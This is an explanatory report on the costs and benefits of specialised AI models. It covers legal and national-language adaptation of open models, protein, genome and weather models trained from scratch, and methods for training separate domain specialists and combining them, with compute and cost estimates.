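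On tasks that Harvey had kept out of training, Tenet completed almost twice as many as the unadapted Kimi K3, a rise of 9 percentage points. Missing one criterion fails the whole task, so a modest improvement in the work can double the completion rate. For example, if every task had 50 independent criteria, a model that met each with 95.3% probability would complete 9% of tasks, and one at 96.6% would complete nearly 18%. Real criteria aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. A lawyer who has to find and fix every omission might still value a modest improvement highly.

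Other results are less convincing. Harvey reports that Tenet completed 20% more contract tasks, but on a 50-task test this is a gain of 2 percentage points, or one task. On a test of corporate legal work from the company Mercor, part of the apparent gain came from Harvey's software for giving the model tools and files, which alone raised the unadapted Kimi K3 from its published score of 58.8% to 67.5%. Mercor also helped Harvey build its training data, although Harvey says Tenet never saw this test during training. On a set of hard professional questions, the score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which is within the margin of error. Like Thomson, Tenet improved at carrying out long tasks but hardly at all at answering difficult questions.

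### Adapting a model to a language or a country

A language community usually needs continued pretraining more than 1,750 graded tasks, and the pretraining is cheaper. Malaquias Junior and colleagues' run on general Portuguese cost about $6,600 on the server.

Basque has far less text. In 2024, the HiTZ research centre at the University of the Basque Country released Latxa, a family of models adapted from Meta's Llama 2. The largest has 70 billion parameters. The researchers had a Basque corpus of about 4.2 billion tokens and trained on roughly 10 billion, repeating the Basque text and adding some English as replay:

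6 × 7×10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 4.2×10²¹ FLOP

This is 16 days of server time, or $6,000, although the model is too large to train on one server. Latxa did much better in Basque than earlier open models. It was competitive with GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, in language proficiency, but remained behind in reading comprehension and factual knowledge. Training Llama 2 on ten billion tokens made it good at Basque but could not make up for its being a weaker base model.

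A community could now start from a much stronger model for a similar amount. Thomson Reuters spent about $186,000 training its large model on 200 billion tokens, so training on 10 billion would cost about $9,300 at the same rate. This would require 128 connected chips for about 14 hours. Collecting the text, testing the model and restoring its ability to follow instructions would cost extra, and the community would need speakers who could judge the model's answers.

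Some governments may care more about how a model discusses their history and politics than about its language. Thomson's first stage is an example of what it can cost to change that. Chen and colleagues followed a public constitution, a written set of principles for how a model should behave. They counted 210 chip-hours for the large model, or about $1,100, and its score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3. But the count appears to include only one of the 201 trials in their search. If all the trials used the large model, the search would have cost about $22,000.

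The change also lowered the model's score on adversarial safety tests from 95.9 to 78.8 and its score on Harvey's legal tasks from 70.6 to 56.3. The later, more expensive stages reversed nearly all of the safety loss and raised the legal score above its original level. A country that paid only for the cheap first stage would have a model that followed its chosen principles more closely but was easier to misuse and worse at long tasks.

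### How long an advantage lasts

The usual cautionary example of training a specialised model from scratch is BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg announced in March 2023. It has 50 billion parameters, and Bloomberg trained it on 569 billion tokens, about half of them financial. By the formula, this took 1.7×10²³ FLOP, which would take the server nearly two years. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year, researchers compared the two models on financial tasks, and GPT-4 did better on most of them without being adapted to finance. BloombergGPT was also much smaller than the leading general models, so the results reflect scale as much as specialisation.

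Adapting a strong open model avoids Bloomberg's worst handicap, but general models still catch up. Chen and colleagues say their base model was roughly level with the frontier of November 2025 and their training made up for as much as seven months of progress by the largest AI companies. Yet GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored only 0.3 points below Thomson in law. A firm that had waited and downloaded GLM-5.2 would have got nearly the same legal average without training anything. Thomson had a clearer lead on safety and values, where a developer's own choices matter more than general progress.

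A firm can also get some of the improvement by running the base model several times per question. Chen and colleagues had the unadapted Qwen3.5 write three answers and combine them into a fourth. The combined answers averaged 71.2 across four groups of tests, compared with 71.9 for a single answer from Thomson. This method takes about four times as much computing, so if a single answer costs one cent, Thomson saves three cents per question. Those savings would repay its final run after 15 million answers and the whole $40 million after 1.3 billion. A large publisher could reach 15 million answers quickly, but a small firm might do better to pay for the extra computing.

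Adaptation still helps newer models, which is evidence for specialising. Harvey trained GLM-5.2 to review the documents for company mergers, a job that can involve up to 80 million tokens. With the same software, the share of criteria the model met rose from 46.1% to 60.1%. Tenet's gains also came on a newer base model. So a specialist can stay ahead of the general model it started from, provided it repeats the training whenever a much better base appears.

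If Thomson Reuters adapted a new base model every seven months, the final runs alone would cost about $770,000 a year. Repeating three months of experiments on all 368 chips each time would raise the annual cost to about $7 million. That figure is probably too high, because Chen and colleagues expect later rounds to go faster now that they have the pipeline. But a LoRA add-on works only with the base it was trained on, so each new base needs a new add-on and fresh tests of learning rates and data mixtures. The documents, tasks and marking criteria remain useful, which makes them a better investment than any one set of parameters.

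Private material might give a firm a longer lead. Harvey trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to remember the contents of a law firm's files, using synthetic files for the test. The trained model completed nearly 10% more tasks and used 58% fewer tokens on those it completed, and Harvey says it competed with leading models at a tenth of the cost per question. Full training of a model that size fits on one server with eight H100s, so individual firms could do it. But real files are messier and full of confidential information that not every lawyer in the firm is allowed to see. CMS raises another concern, that employees may not willingly help to train a system on knowledge they spent decades building if they fear it could replace them.

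Adaptation also changes whom a firm depends on. According to 新智元, Harvey processes 13 trillion tokens a month and used to buy all of them from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have begun to compete for its customers. Owning Tenet strengthens Harvey's position in price negotiations, but its next model will need a base from Moonshot or another open-weight developer. Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026) reports that American businesses seem increasingly comfortable with Chinese models. However, the American or Chinese government could restrict access to future ones.

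Chen and colleagues hope to reduce this dependence by starting each new Thomson model from the previous one. Their own training would then have to match the progress of open-weight developers on a far smaller budget. They don't yet know whether the improvements would build up over several rounds or whether accumulated damage would eventually force them to switch to a new base model.

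## Models of proteins, genomes and weather trained without general text

Thomson and Tenet both started from general models, and BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained from scratch, soon fell behind GPT-4. The best cases for narrow training come from sciences where models trained from scratch on data that contains no ordinary text lead the field.

Protein biology has the most examples of such models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the letters is inexpensive, but finding the shape by experiment can take months, so a model that predicts the shape from the letters is very useful.

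### Why these fields can do without general text

ESM Cambrian (ESMC) is a protein language model from Biohub, a non-profit research organisation. It learns by filling in gaps. The training software hides some of the letters in a protein, and the model gives a probability for each amino acid that could fill each gap:

loss = average of −log p(hidden letter | visible letters)

A model that guessed evenly among 20 amino acids would have a loss of log 20, or about 3.0, while one that gave the right amino acid a 50% chance each time would have a loss of 0.69. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* explains that evolution keeps only the mutations a protein can tolerate, so the amino acid sequence carries traces of the protein's shape and function. The model can learn these patterns without training on text about biology.

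Data is also plentiful. ESMC's training set has 2.8 billion protein sequences, mostly from bulk sequencing of microbes in places such as soil, seawater and animal guts. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2, a model of DNA, on 9.3 trillion base pairs (the letters of DNA), as they report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. That is over a thousand times as many tokens as Malaquias Junior and colleagues found when they searched for Portuguese legal pages.

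Predictions about proteins and weather are easier to check than legal answers, which developers have to pay lawyers to grade. Researchers can compare a predicted protein shape with one from an experiment, and a weather forecast with the weather that followed.

These models are narrow only in comparison with a chatbot. Brixi and colleagues intended Evo 2 to be a generalist model of DNA and trained it on genomes from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. For safety, they left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and Evo 2 predicts those viruses' sequences poorly. Hamidieh and colleagues likewise found that models do badly in a domain missing from their training data. The choice of biological data also mattered. Training on raw genomes of complex organisms, which are mostly DNA that doesn't code for proteins, gave poor results, so the team used more DNA from in and around genes.

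### What the models cost and what they can do

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Compute (FLOP) | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (weather) | 37 million | 39 years of global weather | about 8.5×10²¹ | $12,000 |
| AlphaFold (protein structure) | 93 million in AlphaFold 2 | Known structures and related sequences | 3×10²¹ to 1.5×10²² | $4,000 to $21,000 |
| ESMC 6B (proteins) | 6 billion | 6.2 trillion tokens, including repeats | 2.4×10²³ | $330,000 |
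| ESMFold2 (protein structure) | ESMC 6B plus a structure network | Known and predicted structures | more than 2.4×10²³ | more than $330,000 |
| ESM3 (proteins) | 98 billion | 771 billion distinct tokens | 1.07×10²⁴ | $1.5 million |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion base pairs | 2.25×10²⁴ | $3.1 million |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | under 10²⁶ | under $140 million |
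| Grok 4 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 5×10²⁶ | about $700 million |

**GraphCast.** Google DeepMind published this weather model in 2023. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead, then repeats the step to forecast ten days. Each state has 227 measurements at about a million points on the globe, or some 235 million numbers. The formula C ≈ 6ND doesn't work here because the model reuses its few parameters at every point. DeepMind trained it on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips for about four weeks, which at 40% of peak speed gives the estimate in the table:

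32 × 2.75×10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2.4×10⁶ seconds ≈ 8.5×10²¹ FLOP

GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. But its training data came from the European weather centre, which had used a physics-based model to combine decades of observations into a complete record. The compute for GraphCast's final training run doesn't include the large amount the centre used to produce that record, just as the compute for fine-tuning a language model doesn't include another developer's pretraining.

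DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved much of the problem of predicting protein structure in 2020. It uses a multiple sequence alignment, in which related proteins from many species are lined up letter by letter. If two positions tend to mutate together, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 64 older TPU chips, using roughly 3×10²¹ FLOP. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's compute at about 150 times AlphaFold's, which implies 1.5×10²² FLOP for AlphaFold, but doesn't specify which version.

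**ESM3.** The start-up EvolutionaryScale, whose team has since joined Biohub, trained ESM3 on the sequence, structure and function of 2.78 billion proteins. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports the training compute. One pass through 771 billion tokens would take only 4.5×10²³ FLOP, so the reported total implies about 2.4 passes. ESM3 can design proteins to a user's specifications, and Hayes and colleagues used it to generate a new fluorescent protein.

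Biohub released ESMC 6B, the largest ESMC model, and ESMFold2 in 2026. Biohub's model card, *ESMC 6B*, puts the model's training compute at 2.37×10²³ FLOP, less than a quarter of ESM3's. ESMFold2 adds a structure network to a frozen ESMC 6B and can predict how proteins fit together without an alignment. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMFold2 predicted 50% of antibody complexes acceptably without alignments, compared with 47% for AlphaFold 3 with them. Each figure has a margin of 2 percentage points, so the difference could be noise. With alignments, ESMFold2 reached 53%.

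Biohub's *ESMFold2* lists structures from the AlphaFold database among the model's training data, and Latent Space's *ESM* points out that this makes the model partly a distillation of its rival, AlphaFold. Biohub (2026) also ran laboratory tests on small proteins that its researchers had designed with ESMFold2 to attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of them worked, depending on the target.

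The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, built Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities. Brixi and colleagues report that Evo 2, without being trained on the task, was the best model at predicting whether mutations outside genes cause disease. For mutations in proteins, it was competitive with the best protein language models of a similar type.

### Compute in biology has grown more slowly since about 2021

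Villalobos and Atanasov, who work on Epoch AI's data on more than 360 biology models, found that training compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and then more slowly. Epoch AI fitted separate trends for language models of proteins or DNA and for specialised tools such as AlphaFold:

| Type of model | When growth slowed | Growth per year since then | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and DNA language models | May 2021 | 3.7 times | 2.0 to 6.0 |
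| Specialised tools | May 2022 | 2.2 times | 1.1 to 7.4 |

Frontier language models have grown about fivefold a year, so on these estimates biology models are falling further behind. But the trends rest on just 18 language models and 17 specialised tools, including the four largest of each type at any given time. When Epoch AI used the ten largest, specialised tools seemed to be growing faster than the language models. The data also do not rule out steady growth with no slowdown.

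The largest protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the largest specialised tools. This is probably partly because AlphaFold receives evolutionary evidence in each alignment, while a protein language model has to learn it during training. But antibodies mutate so quickly that they often have no useful alignment, which is one reason the ESM team preferred to train on more sequences.

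A shortage of data may explain some of the slowdown. ESMC's predecessor, ESM2, had up to 15 billion parameters and was trained on about 50 million sequences. *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology* attributes the plateau in ESM2's performance to this small training set. ESMC was trained on 56 times as many sequences, and its 6-billion-parameter version beats the largest ESM2 by a wide margin. In a report on 1,196 newer biology models, Epoch AI likewise concludes that progress depends more on the quality and availability of data than on compute.

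### How much narrowness saves

Narrow models can lead their fields with less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, a frontier model. Evo 2 used about 1/220 as much, ESMC 6B about 1/2,100 and GraphCast about 1/59,000. But a Claude model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would have used only about 44 times as much as Evo 2. Brixi and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, a strong general model released shortly before Evo 2, at 3.28×10²⁴ FLOP, and Evo 2 used more than two-thirds of that. The small fractions in the Grok 4 comparison partly reflect how much the largest AI companies spend.

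These fractions also don't measure what a developer saves by leaving out general text. A legal model trained without text on chemistry or cooking still needs the grammar and common sense that those subjects share with law, while a protein model seems to need almost nothing from ordinary text.

In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly. They trained one small structure predictor on amino acid letters alone, and another on the internal representations that Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, produced from the same letters. They scored the predictions by TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match and usually above 0.5 when the overall fold is right. The letters alone gave 0.346 and Qwen's representations gave 0.347, so Qwen's general training apparently added almost nothing. When the team trained Qwen on proteins and added information from ESM2, the score rose to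 0.712.

By contrast, Hernandez and colleagues found that when little Python code was available for training, pretraining on ordinary text could help as much as adding hundreds of times that amount of code. The success of protein models is therefore weak evidence that a legal or medical model could do without general training. A medical model that reads only scans might manage without it, but one that reads doctors' notes probably couldn't.

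### What more compute buys within a field

Protein language models still improve with scale, so AlphaFold's low cost may not mean that a small laboratory can compete indefinitely. Biohub measured how well each ESMC model identified pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, with no sign of levelling off at 6 billion parameters. Yoo reports that ESMFold2's structure predictions improved in the same way when its underlying language model used more compute.

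When performance improves steadily with the logarithm of compute, each equal gain takes several times more compute than the last. Liu, Shi and colleagues tested two sizes of SimpleFold, an open structure predictor, on three sets of proteins. The version with 3 billion parameters was 30 times larger than the one with 100 million, but its scores were only modestly higher, by between 0.043 and 0.047.

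Better information can matter far more than extra computing power. On one of those sets, another open predictor, OpenDDE, scored 0.438 from the sequence alone and 0.938 with an alignment. The comparison overstates the benefit of alignments, because the sequence database had no cutoff date and OpenDDE may be designed to depend on them. Still, a laboratory with good data on a family of proteins may gain more from using it well than from renting more chips.

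Extra computing at prediction time is another cheap way to improve accuracy. Neurohive reports that ESMFold2's success rate on antibody complexes rose from 49% to 65% when it made 1,000 predictions and picked the one with the highest confidence score. A prediction for about 1,000 amino acids takes 15.8 seconds on one H100, so 1,000 predictions would cost about $9.

The largest training runs are beyond a small laboratory's budget. The $330,000 for ESMC 6B is the size of a substantial research grant, and even that model's training run exceeded 10²³ FLOP, the level at which a former US rule required developers to report biological models. Actual costs are probably higher than the table's estimates. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* says that Evo 2 trained for several months on over 2,000 H100s. Three months on 2,000 chips would cost $8.6 million,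 nearly three times the table's estimate for Evo 2. Epoch AI puts the cost of even a 10²⁴ FLOP run in the high millions of dollars.

Separate development is already normal in biology, where most laboratories don't need a run of that size. Universities built the vast majority of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's report, although companies account for far more of the 72 it considers notable. Most models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a few of them, but the estimates start at 10¹⁷ FLOP, about four minutes on one H100.

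About a fifth of the models (253) are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and 58 of those are based on ESM2. Fine-tuning can be cheap. In the Calpha project, Liu, Shi and colleagues combined ESM2, Qwen and SimpleFold into a chatbot that can predict protein structures. By the formula, training Qwen on 2 billion tokens took about 9 hours of server time, and connecting it to the larger version of SimpleFold took 11 hours on eight H200s, a newer Nvidia chip. The final training cost a few hundred dollars, not counting experiments, because other organisations had already trained all three parts.

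### Whether general models have caught up

General models are still very poor at writing out a protein's structure. Liu, Shi and colleagues asked four current chat models to give the coordinates for 180 proteins without using tools. The table shows average TM-scores on the three sets.

| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | Recent structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.147 |
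| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.197 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| ESMFold | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

Even ESMFold, the specialist model that preceded ESMFold2, is far ahead of the chat models. However, writing hundreds of coordinates as text is an awkward way to predict a protein's shape, and these scores understate what the chat models have learned about proteins.

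In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) asked general models easier questions about structure, using 12 proteins that had no close relative in the public structure database before June 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly labelled 76% of positions as helix, strand or neither, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 57%. Of the pairs of distant positions it predicted would touch in the folded protein, 37% did, compared with 8% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 2% by chance. These results show rapid progress, but they don't show that general models match specialist tools, because Mungall and Joachimiak didn't run those tools on the same proteins.

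On two other tasks, general models come closer:

- **Predicting the next amino acid.** Mungall and Joachimiak cite a report by Tu and Chen, who found that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did about as well as dedicated protein language models. In their own repeat of the test, Fable 5.2 was right 41% of the time at its higher setting, compared with 59% in the original. It scored only 12% on shuffled sequences, so it had clearly learned something about real proteins.
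- **Ranking variants of a protein.** In a benchmark called PG-LLM, with 276 tasks, the best of 13 general models beat most tools that use only the sequence. The leading specialist was still better.

General models can also combine a sequence with what biologists have written about it, which specialist models cannot. When Mungall and Joachimiak changed a single amino acid that an enzyme needs to work, Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of 58 altered enzymes as active. It classified all 58 as active when they made the same kind of change somewhere harmless. The model also gives wrong answers with complete confidence, so a biologist would have to check its answers.

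Putting both abilities in one model has not yet improved structure prediction. Calpha scored slightly below a version of SimpleFold that received ESM2's information directly, and clearly below it on proteins of 300 to 600 amino acids. Qwen's score on a 350-question test of general questions also fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. For now, a general model would get better structure predictions by running ESMFold2 as a separate tool.

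The weather model GraphCast produces a full ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. A language model that wrote the forecast as text at the same resolution would have to produce at least 235 million tokens for each six-hour step.

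## Dividing a corpus among specialist models that train separately

A protein model or a legal model serves one field, but a group that wants to cover every field can divide a general corpus among its members. Each member trains a specialist on one part, and a small program sends each question to the right specialist. The members' machines hardly need to communicate during training, because each specialist trains independently. Training specialists on narrow domains could therefore help decentralise training even if it saved no compute.

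This arrangement falls between separate development and a decentralised run. Each member trains alone, but together they produce one system that covers many fields.

### The procedure

The basic method comes from Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*. Researchers at Apple later worked out how to divide the compute between shared and separate training. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, use five steps:

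1. Cluster the corpus into K domains. The software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar passages. The main experiments used 16 clusters of web text.
2. Train one seed model on D tokens from the whole corpus.
3. Copy the seed K times.
4. Train each copy on D' tokens from its own cluster, with no contact between copies.
5. Compare the opening of each query with the centre of every cluster, and send the query to the nearest specialist.

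The total number of training tokens is:

D + K × D'

In one experiment, the seed trained on 340 billion tokens and each of the 16 specialists on about 24 billion more, for a total of roughly 720 billion.

Li and colleagues defined the domains by the source of each document (court opinions, code, Reddit). Their eight specialists, with 1.3 billion parameters each, had an average perplexity of 14.6, compared with 16.3 for a single model of that size. When they divided the same text at random to check that the domains matter, perplexity rose to 18.9, which was worse than the single model's.

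### When to split

A token of shared pretraining helps all 16 specialists, but a token of specialised training may help its one specialist more. Seto and colleagues show that, with K specialists, splitting becomes better than continuing shared pretraining when a token from a specialist's own domain lowers its loss more than K times as much as a general token would.

An experiment with made-up phonebooks illustrated the trade-off between shared and separate training. A small model with 12.9 million parameters was trained to memorise two books of 80,000 entries, each pairing a six-letter name with a 22-digit number. When the books were identical, more shared training was always better. When the books had half their entries in common, or none, accuracy peaked with 20% to 40% of the training shared, then fell to zero as that share rose further, because one model couldn't hold both books. With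 twice as much training, specialists that split very early memorised everything.

Results on real text were similar. More shared training mostly made the result worse for two very different clusters of web pages but helped for two similar ones. Law and tax might therefore share a model for longer than law and chemistry.

To find the best moment to split, Seto and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss on one domain:

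L = E₀ + E_Δ + A/(D'^α₁ + c × D^α₂) + B/N^κ

E_Δ = E_p / [(1 + (N/N_s)^γ₁) × (1 + (D'/D_s)^γ₂)]

N is the number of parameters in one specialist, and every letter except N, D and D' is a fitted constant. Both kinds of training reduce the A term, at different rates. E_Δ is an extra loss floor for a model that has to cover every domain. It shrinks as the model gets larger or trains on more text from the domain. Fitted to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the formula predicted losses at 2.7 billion with an average error of 0.012.

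Under the formula, the recommended number of shared tokens grows with the budget, but their share of the total falls. Larger models should also split later. With the same total compute, the recommended share was 47% for models with 1.3 billion parameters and about 63% for models with 2.7 billion. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, with budgets of 120 to 360 billion tokens, specialists without shared pretraining did much worse than a single model. Splitting after about 40 billion tokens gave roughly the same accuracy as never splitting, and accuracy peaked near the recommended splitting point.

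The best number of domains also depends on the amount of training. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, four domains worked best when shared pretraining was short, but 16 did as well when it was longer. An earlier paper, *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023), likewise found that the best number rises with the amount of text, since too many clusters leave each specialist with too little text.

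### What the fifty-fold figure compares

Seto and colleagues estimate that, at large budgets, ordinary pretraining needs up to 50 times as much data to reach the same loss as specialists that split at the best point. They compare the specialists with a single model the size of one specialist. That model's size sets a limit below which its loss can't fall, and close to that limit even a huge amount of extra data barely lowers the loss, so a modest difference in loss can look like an enormous saving in data. With the data exponent that Luo and colleagues measured for code, cutting the part of the loss that depends on data by 70% takes more than 50 times as much text.

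Together, the 16 specialists also have 16 times as many parameters as the model they are compared with. A developer with that much data and compute would train a larger model. Seto and colleagues trained one too, using the same training compute, about 5.6×10²¹ FLOP, for every system in the table. The last column averages each system's scores on eight tests of knowledge and common sense.

| System | Total parameters | Parameters used per query | Average score (%) |
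|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 62.3 |
| 16 specialists | 21 billion | 1.3 billion | 64.3 |
| One model | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |
| 16 specialists | 43 billion | 2.7 billion | 65.6 |
| One model | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 65.1 |

The larger specialists beat the 6.7-billion-parameter model by only 0.6 points on average, and each system scored higher on four of the eight tests. However, the specialists use 2.5 times less compute to answer each query. The smallest single model was a weak baseline because it trained on over 550 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

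The gain was larger on specialised text. On five collections of technical and legal writing, the average perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter specialists was 9% lower than that of a single model of the same size. Perplexity fell most on legal text, from 5.76 to 4.85. Again, a larger single model might have closed much of the gap.

Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on training compute more directly in *No Need to Talk*. They trained 32 specialists with 335 million parameters each and got a perplexity of 9.07, while a single model with 1.3 billion parameters got 9.11. The specialists used 2.5×10²¹ FLOP and the single model 2.2×10²¹, so splitting saved no training compute, though it cut the compute needed to answer by about two-thirds. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the specialists also needed over four times as much text in total, which would be a serious drawback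 in a field with little text.

Gururangan and colleagues report a better result. Their system had 16 specialists with 1.3 billion parameters each and used four at a time. It matched the perplexity of a single 6.7-billion-parameter model with 3.5 times less training compute. Both systems started from open models that Meta had already trained, and the compute comparison includes that pretraining. The larger starting model had taken far more compute to train, which probably explains part of the saving.

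A mixture-of-experts model is an even stronger competitor. Like a group of specialists, this single network stores many parameters but uses few at a time, because each token passes through only a few of its many alternative blocks, called experts. Unlike the specialists, these experts train together on closely connected chips. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that such models can outperform ordinary ones even with the same total number of parameters. A single mixture-of-experts model with 43 billion parameters might therefore outperform the 16 specialists in the table, but Seto and colleagues didn't train one.

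They did split a smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 3.8 billion parameters in total, into 16 specialists. This lowered average perplexity by only 2.2% compared with training the same model on everything, and two-fifths of the improvement came from one of the 16 clusters. Much of the benefit of splitting may come from storing more parameters, which a mixture-of-experts model already does. Gururangan and colleagues found that their specialists beat a mixture-of-experts model at larger compute budgets, but the mixture-of-experts model trained so unstably that it did worse than an ordinary model.

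Compared with a well-chosen single model, splitting therefore seems to reduce training compute by anything from nothing to a factor of about three. It more dependably reduces the compute needed per answer and the need for connected machines. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 2.7-billion-parameter specialist takes about 43 gigabytes of memory, plus working space, which fits on one H100.

### Combining models whose owners keep their data

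Separate training also suits data owners who can't share their text, such as hospitals with patient records. They can share trained parameters instead, but combining independently trained models is difficult.

Li and colleagues tried averaging the parameters of their specialists into one ordinary-sized model. This worked if the specialists had started from a partly trained seed and the average gave more weight to the relevant ones. Without the seed, perplexity was in the thousands. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) turned the specialists into the experts of one mixture-of-experts model. The combined model then needed more training as a whole, which again requires connected machines and pooled data. *MixtureKit* (2025) describes a variant, Branch-Train-Stitch, that keeps the specialists intact and passes information between them through a central hub model.

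Soup-of-Experts solves a different problem. Ablin, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Soup-of-Experts*, train a bank of parameters from which they can make a small specialist on demand:

Θ = S + α₁E₁ + … + αₙEₙ

S is a set of shared parameters, each E is an expert the same size as the finished model, and a small network sets the weights α to suit the mixture of domains that the user needs. Most of the experiments used 128 experts and produced models with 110 million parameters. A hospital could get a specialist model this way in moments, without training anything. Soup-of-Experts therefore makes specialised models easier to distribute, but all the experts train together, so one organisation has to run the whole training job.

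*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) decentralises more of the training. It starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters, and trains the copy on private text. The original layers stay in place beside the copy, and only the copy and its routing information change during training. Because every owner's copy is trained alongside the same public model, the copies also work reasonably well with each other. Each owner then hands over the trained layers and a list of numbers describing the domain. The combined model uses these lists to select the experts that process each token.

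Shi and colleagues simulated seven private collections, including news, academic papers and Reddit posts. Across a broad set of tests, the public model averaged 42.4%, the best earlier merging method averaged 47.6% and FlexOlmo averaged 52.4%. In a smaller version with four experts, training the copies without the public model alongside them reduced the score from 46.7% to 38.8%.

The smaller version also allowed a comparison with a mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together. With equal compute, the joint model could process only half as much text and scored 46.3%, against FlexOlmo's 47.8%. With the same text and twice the compute, the joint model scored 51.5%. Keeping the data apart therefore produces a weaker model from the same text, but a group of hospitals may be legally unable to pool their records.

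An owner can withdraw later by removing its expert. Taking out the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected unrelated tasks. Removing an expert ends the owner's influence completely only if the public model never trained on the same data.

Sharing parameters still carries some privacy risk. Shi and colleagues gave each model the openings of 10,000 documents from the maths collection and tried to make it reproduce the rest. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo, 1.6% from a separate maths model and 0.1% from a model that had never trained on the collection. A rate of 0.7% may be acceptable for textbooks, but it would expose 70 of 10,000 medical records. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training methods that add noise to limit what the parameters can reveal about any one record.

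FlexOlmo covers pretraining, and its successor extends the approach to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added separate experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning failed when they froze all the shared layers, so they trained a separate copy of those layers with each expert and averaged the copies afterwards. The combined model scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a single model retrained on everything, but its coding score was much lower, at 49.9 against 59.6.

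The separate experts were easier to update. Swapping in a better coding expert raised the coding score by 16.5 points and changed the score in every other category by less than 2. However, the team had to train the part that chooses between experts on a small sample of fine-tuning data from every domain, so owners who can't share any data would need a substitute. Averaging the parameters of fully trained specialists produced a nearly useless model, with a score of 6.5. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) attributes such failures to specialists drifting too far apart. Its method trains each specialist on a mixture that favours its own domain but includes the others.

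### Who trains the seed

The shared part of the training is the hardest to disperse. The table shows its estimated cost at $2 per H100-hour. Training times are calculated from the reported speeds, assuming a FlexOlmo expert trains at the same speed as its seed.

| System | Shared seed | One specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Seto and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters each | 340 billion tokens, $6,800 | 24 billion tokens, $475 |
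| FlexOlmo, starting from 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens, $74,000 | 50 billion tokens, about $3,700 |

The FlexOlmo seed took three days to train on 512 H100s, or 64 eight-chip servers working together. A university department could train a specialist, but training the seed requires a small data centre, unless the group uses methods that keep one model synchronised over slow connections. The seed also accounts for most of the training that any single participant relies on. In Seto and colleagues' system, a law firm that used only the legal specialist would rely on 364 billion tokens of training, 93% of them from the seed.

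A group might manage with a shorter seed phase. Li and colleagues got the best results when 40% to 60% of the compute went to the seed, but 10% was enough for most of the benefit. The choice of seed text mattered less than they expected. Even specialists started from a seed trained only on JavaScript code outperformed a single model trained with the same total compute, although a varied corpus worked best.

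Filippova and colleagues trained their specialists without a seed, starting from random parameters. The specialists shared only the routers, tiny language models with 4.4 million parameters that divided up the text. The routers exchanged data about 100 times during training, with less than 6 megabytes per router each time. The largest system had 32 specialists with 1.3 billion parameters each, trained on 2 trillion tokens in total, or about 63 billion per specialist. The unseeded specialists that performed badly in Seto and colleagues' experiments had no more than about 23 billion tokens each. A seed may therefore be unnecessary when every domain has plenty of text, but a specialist trained on the Portuguese legal corpus, with 8.4 billion tokens, would probably still need one.

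Most groups would find it easier to use an existing open model as the seed, as Gururangan and colleagues did. Shi and colleagues also added maths and code experts to a public model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The combined model scored 52.8%, compared with 49.8% for the standard version trained with the same compute in the final stage, but it needed 2.5 times as much compute to run.

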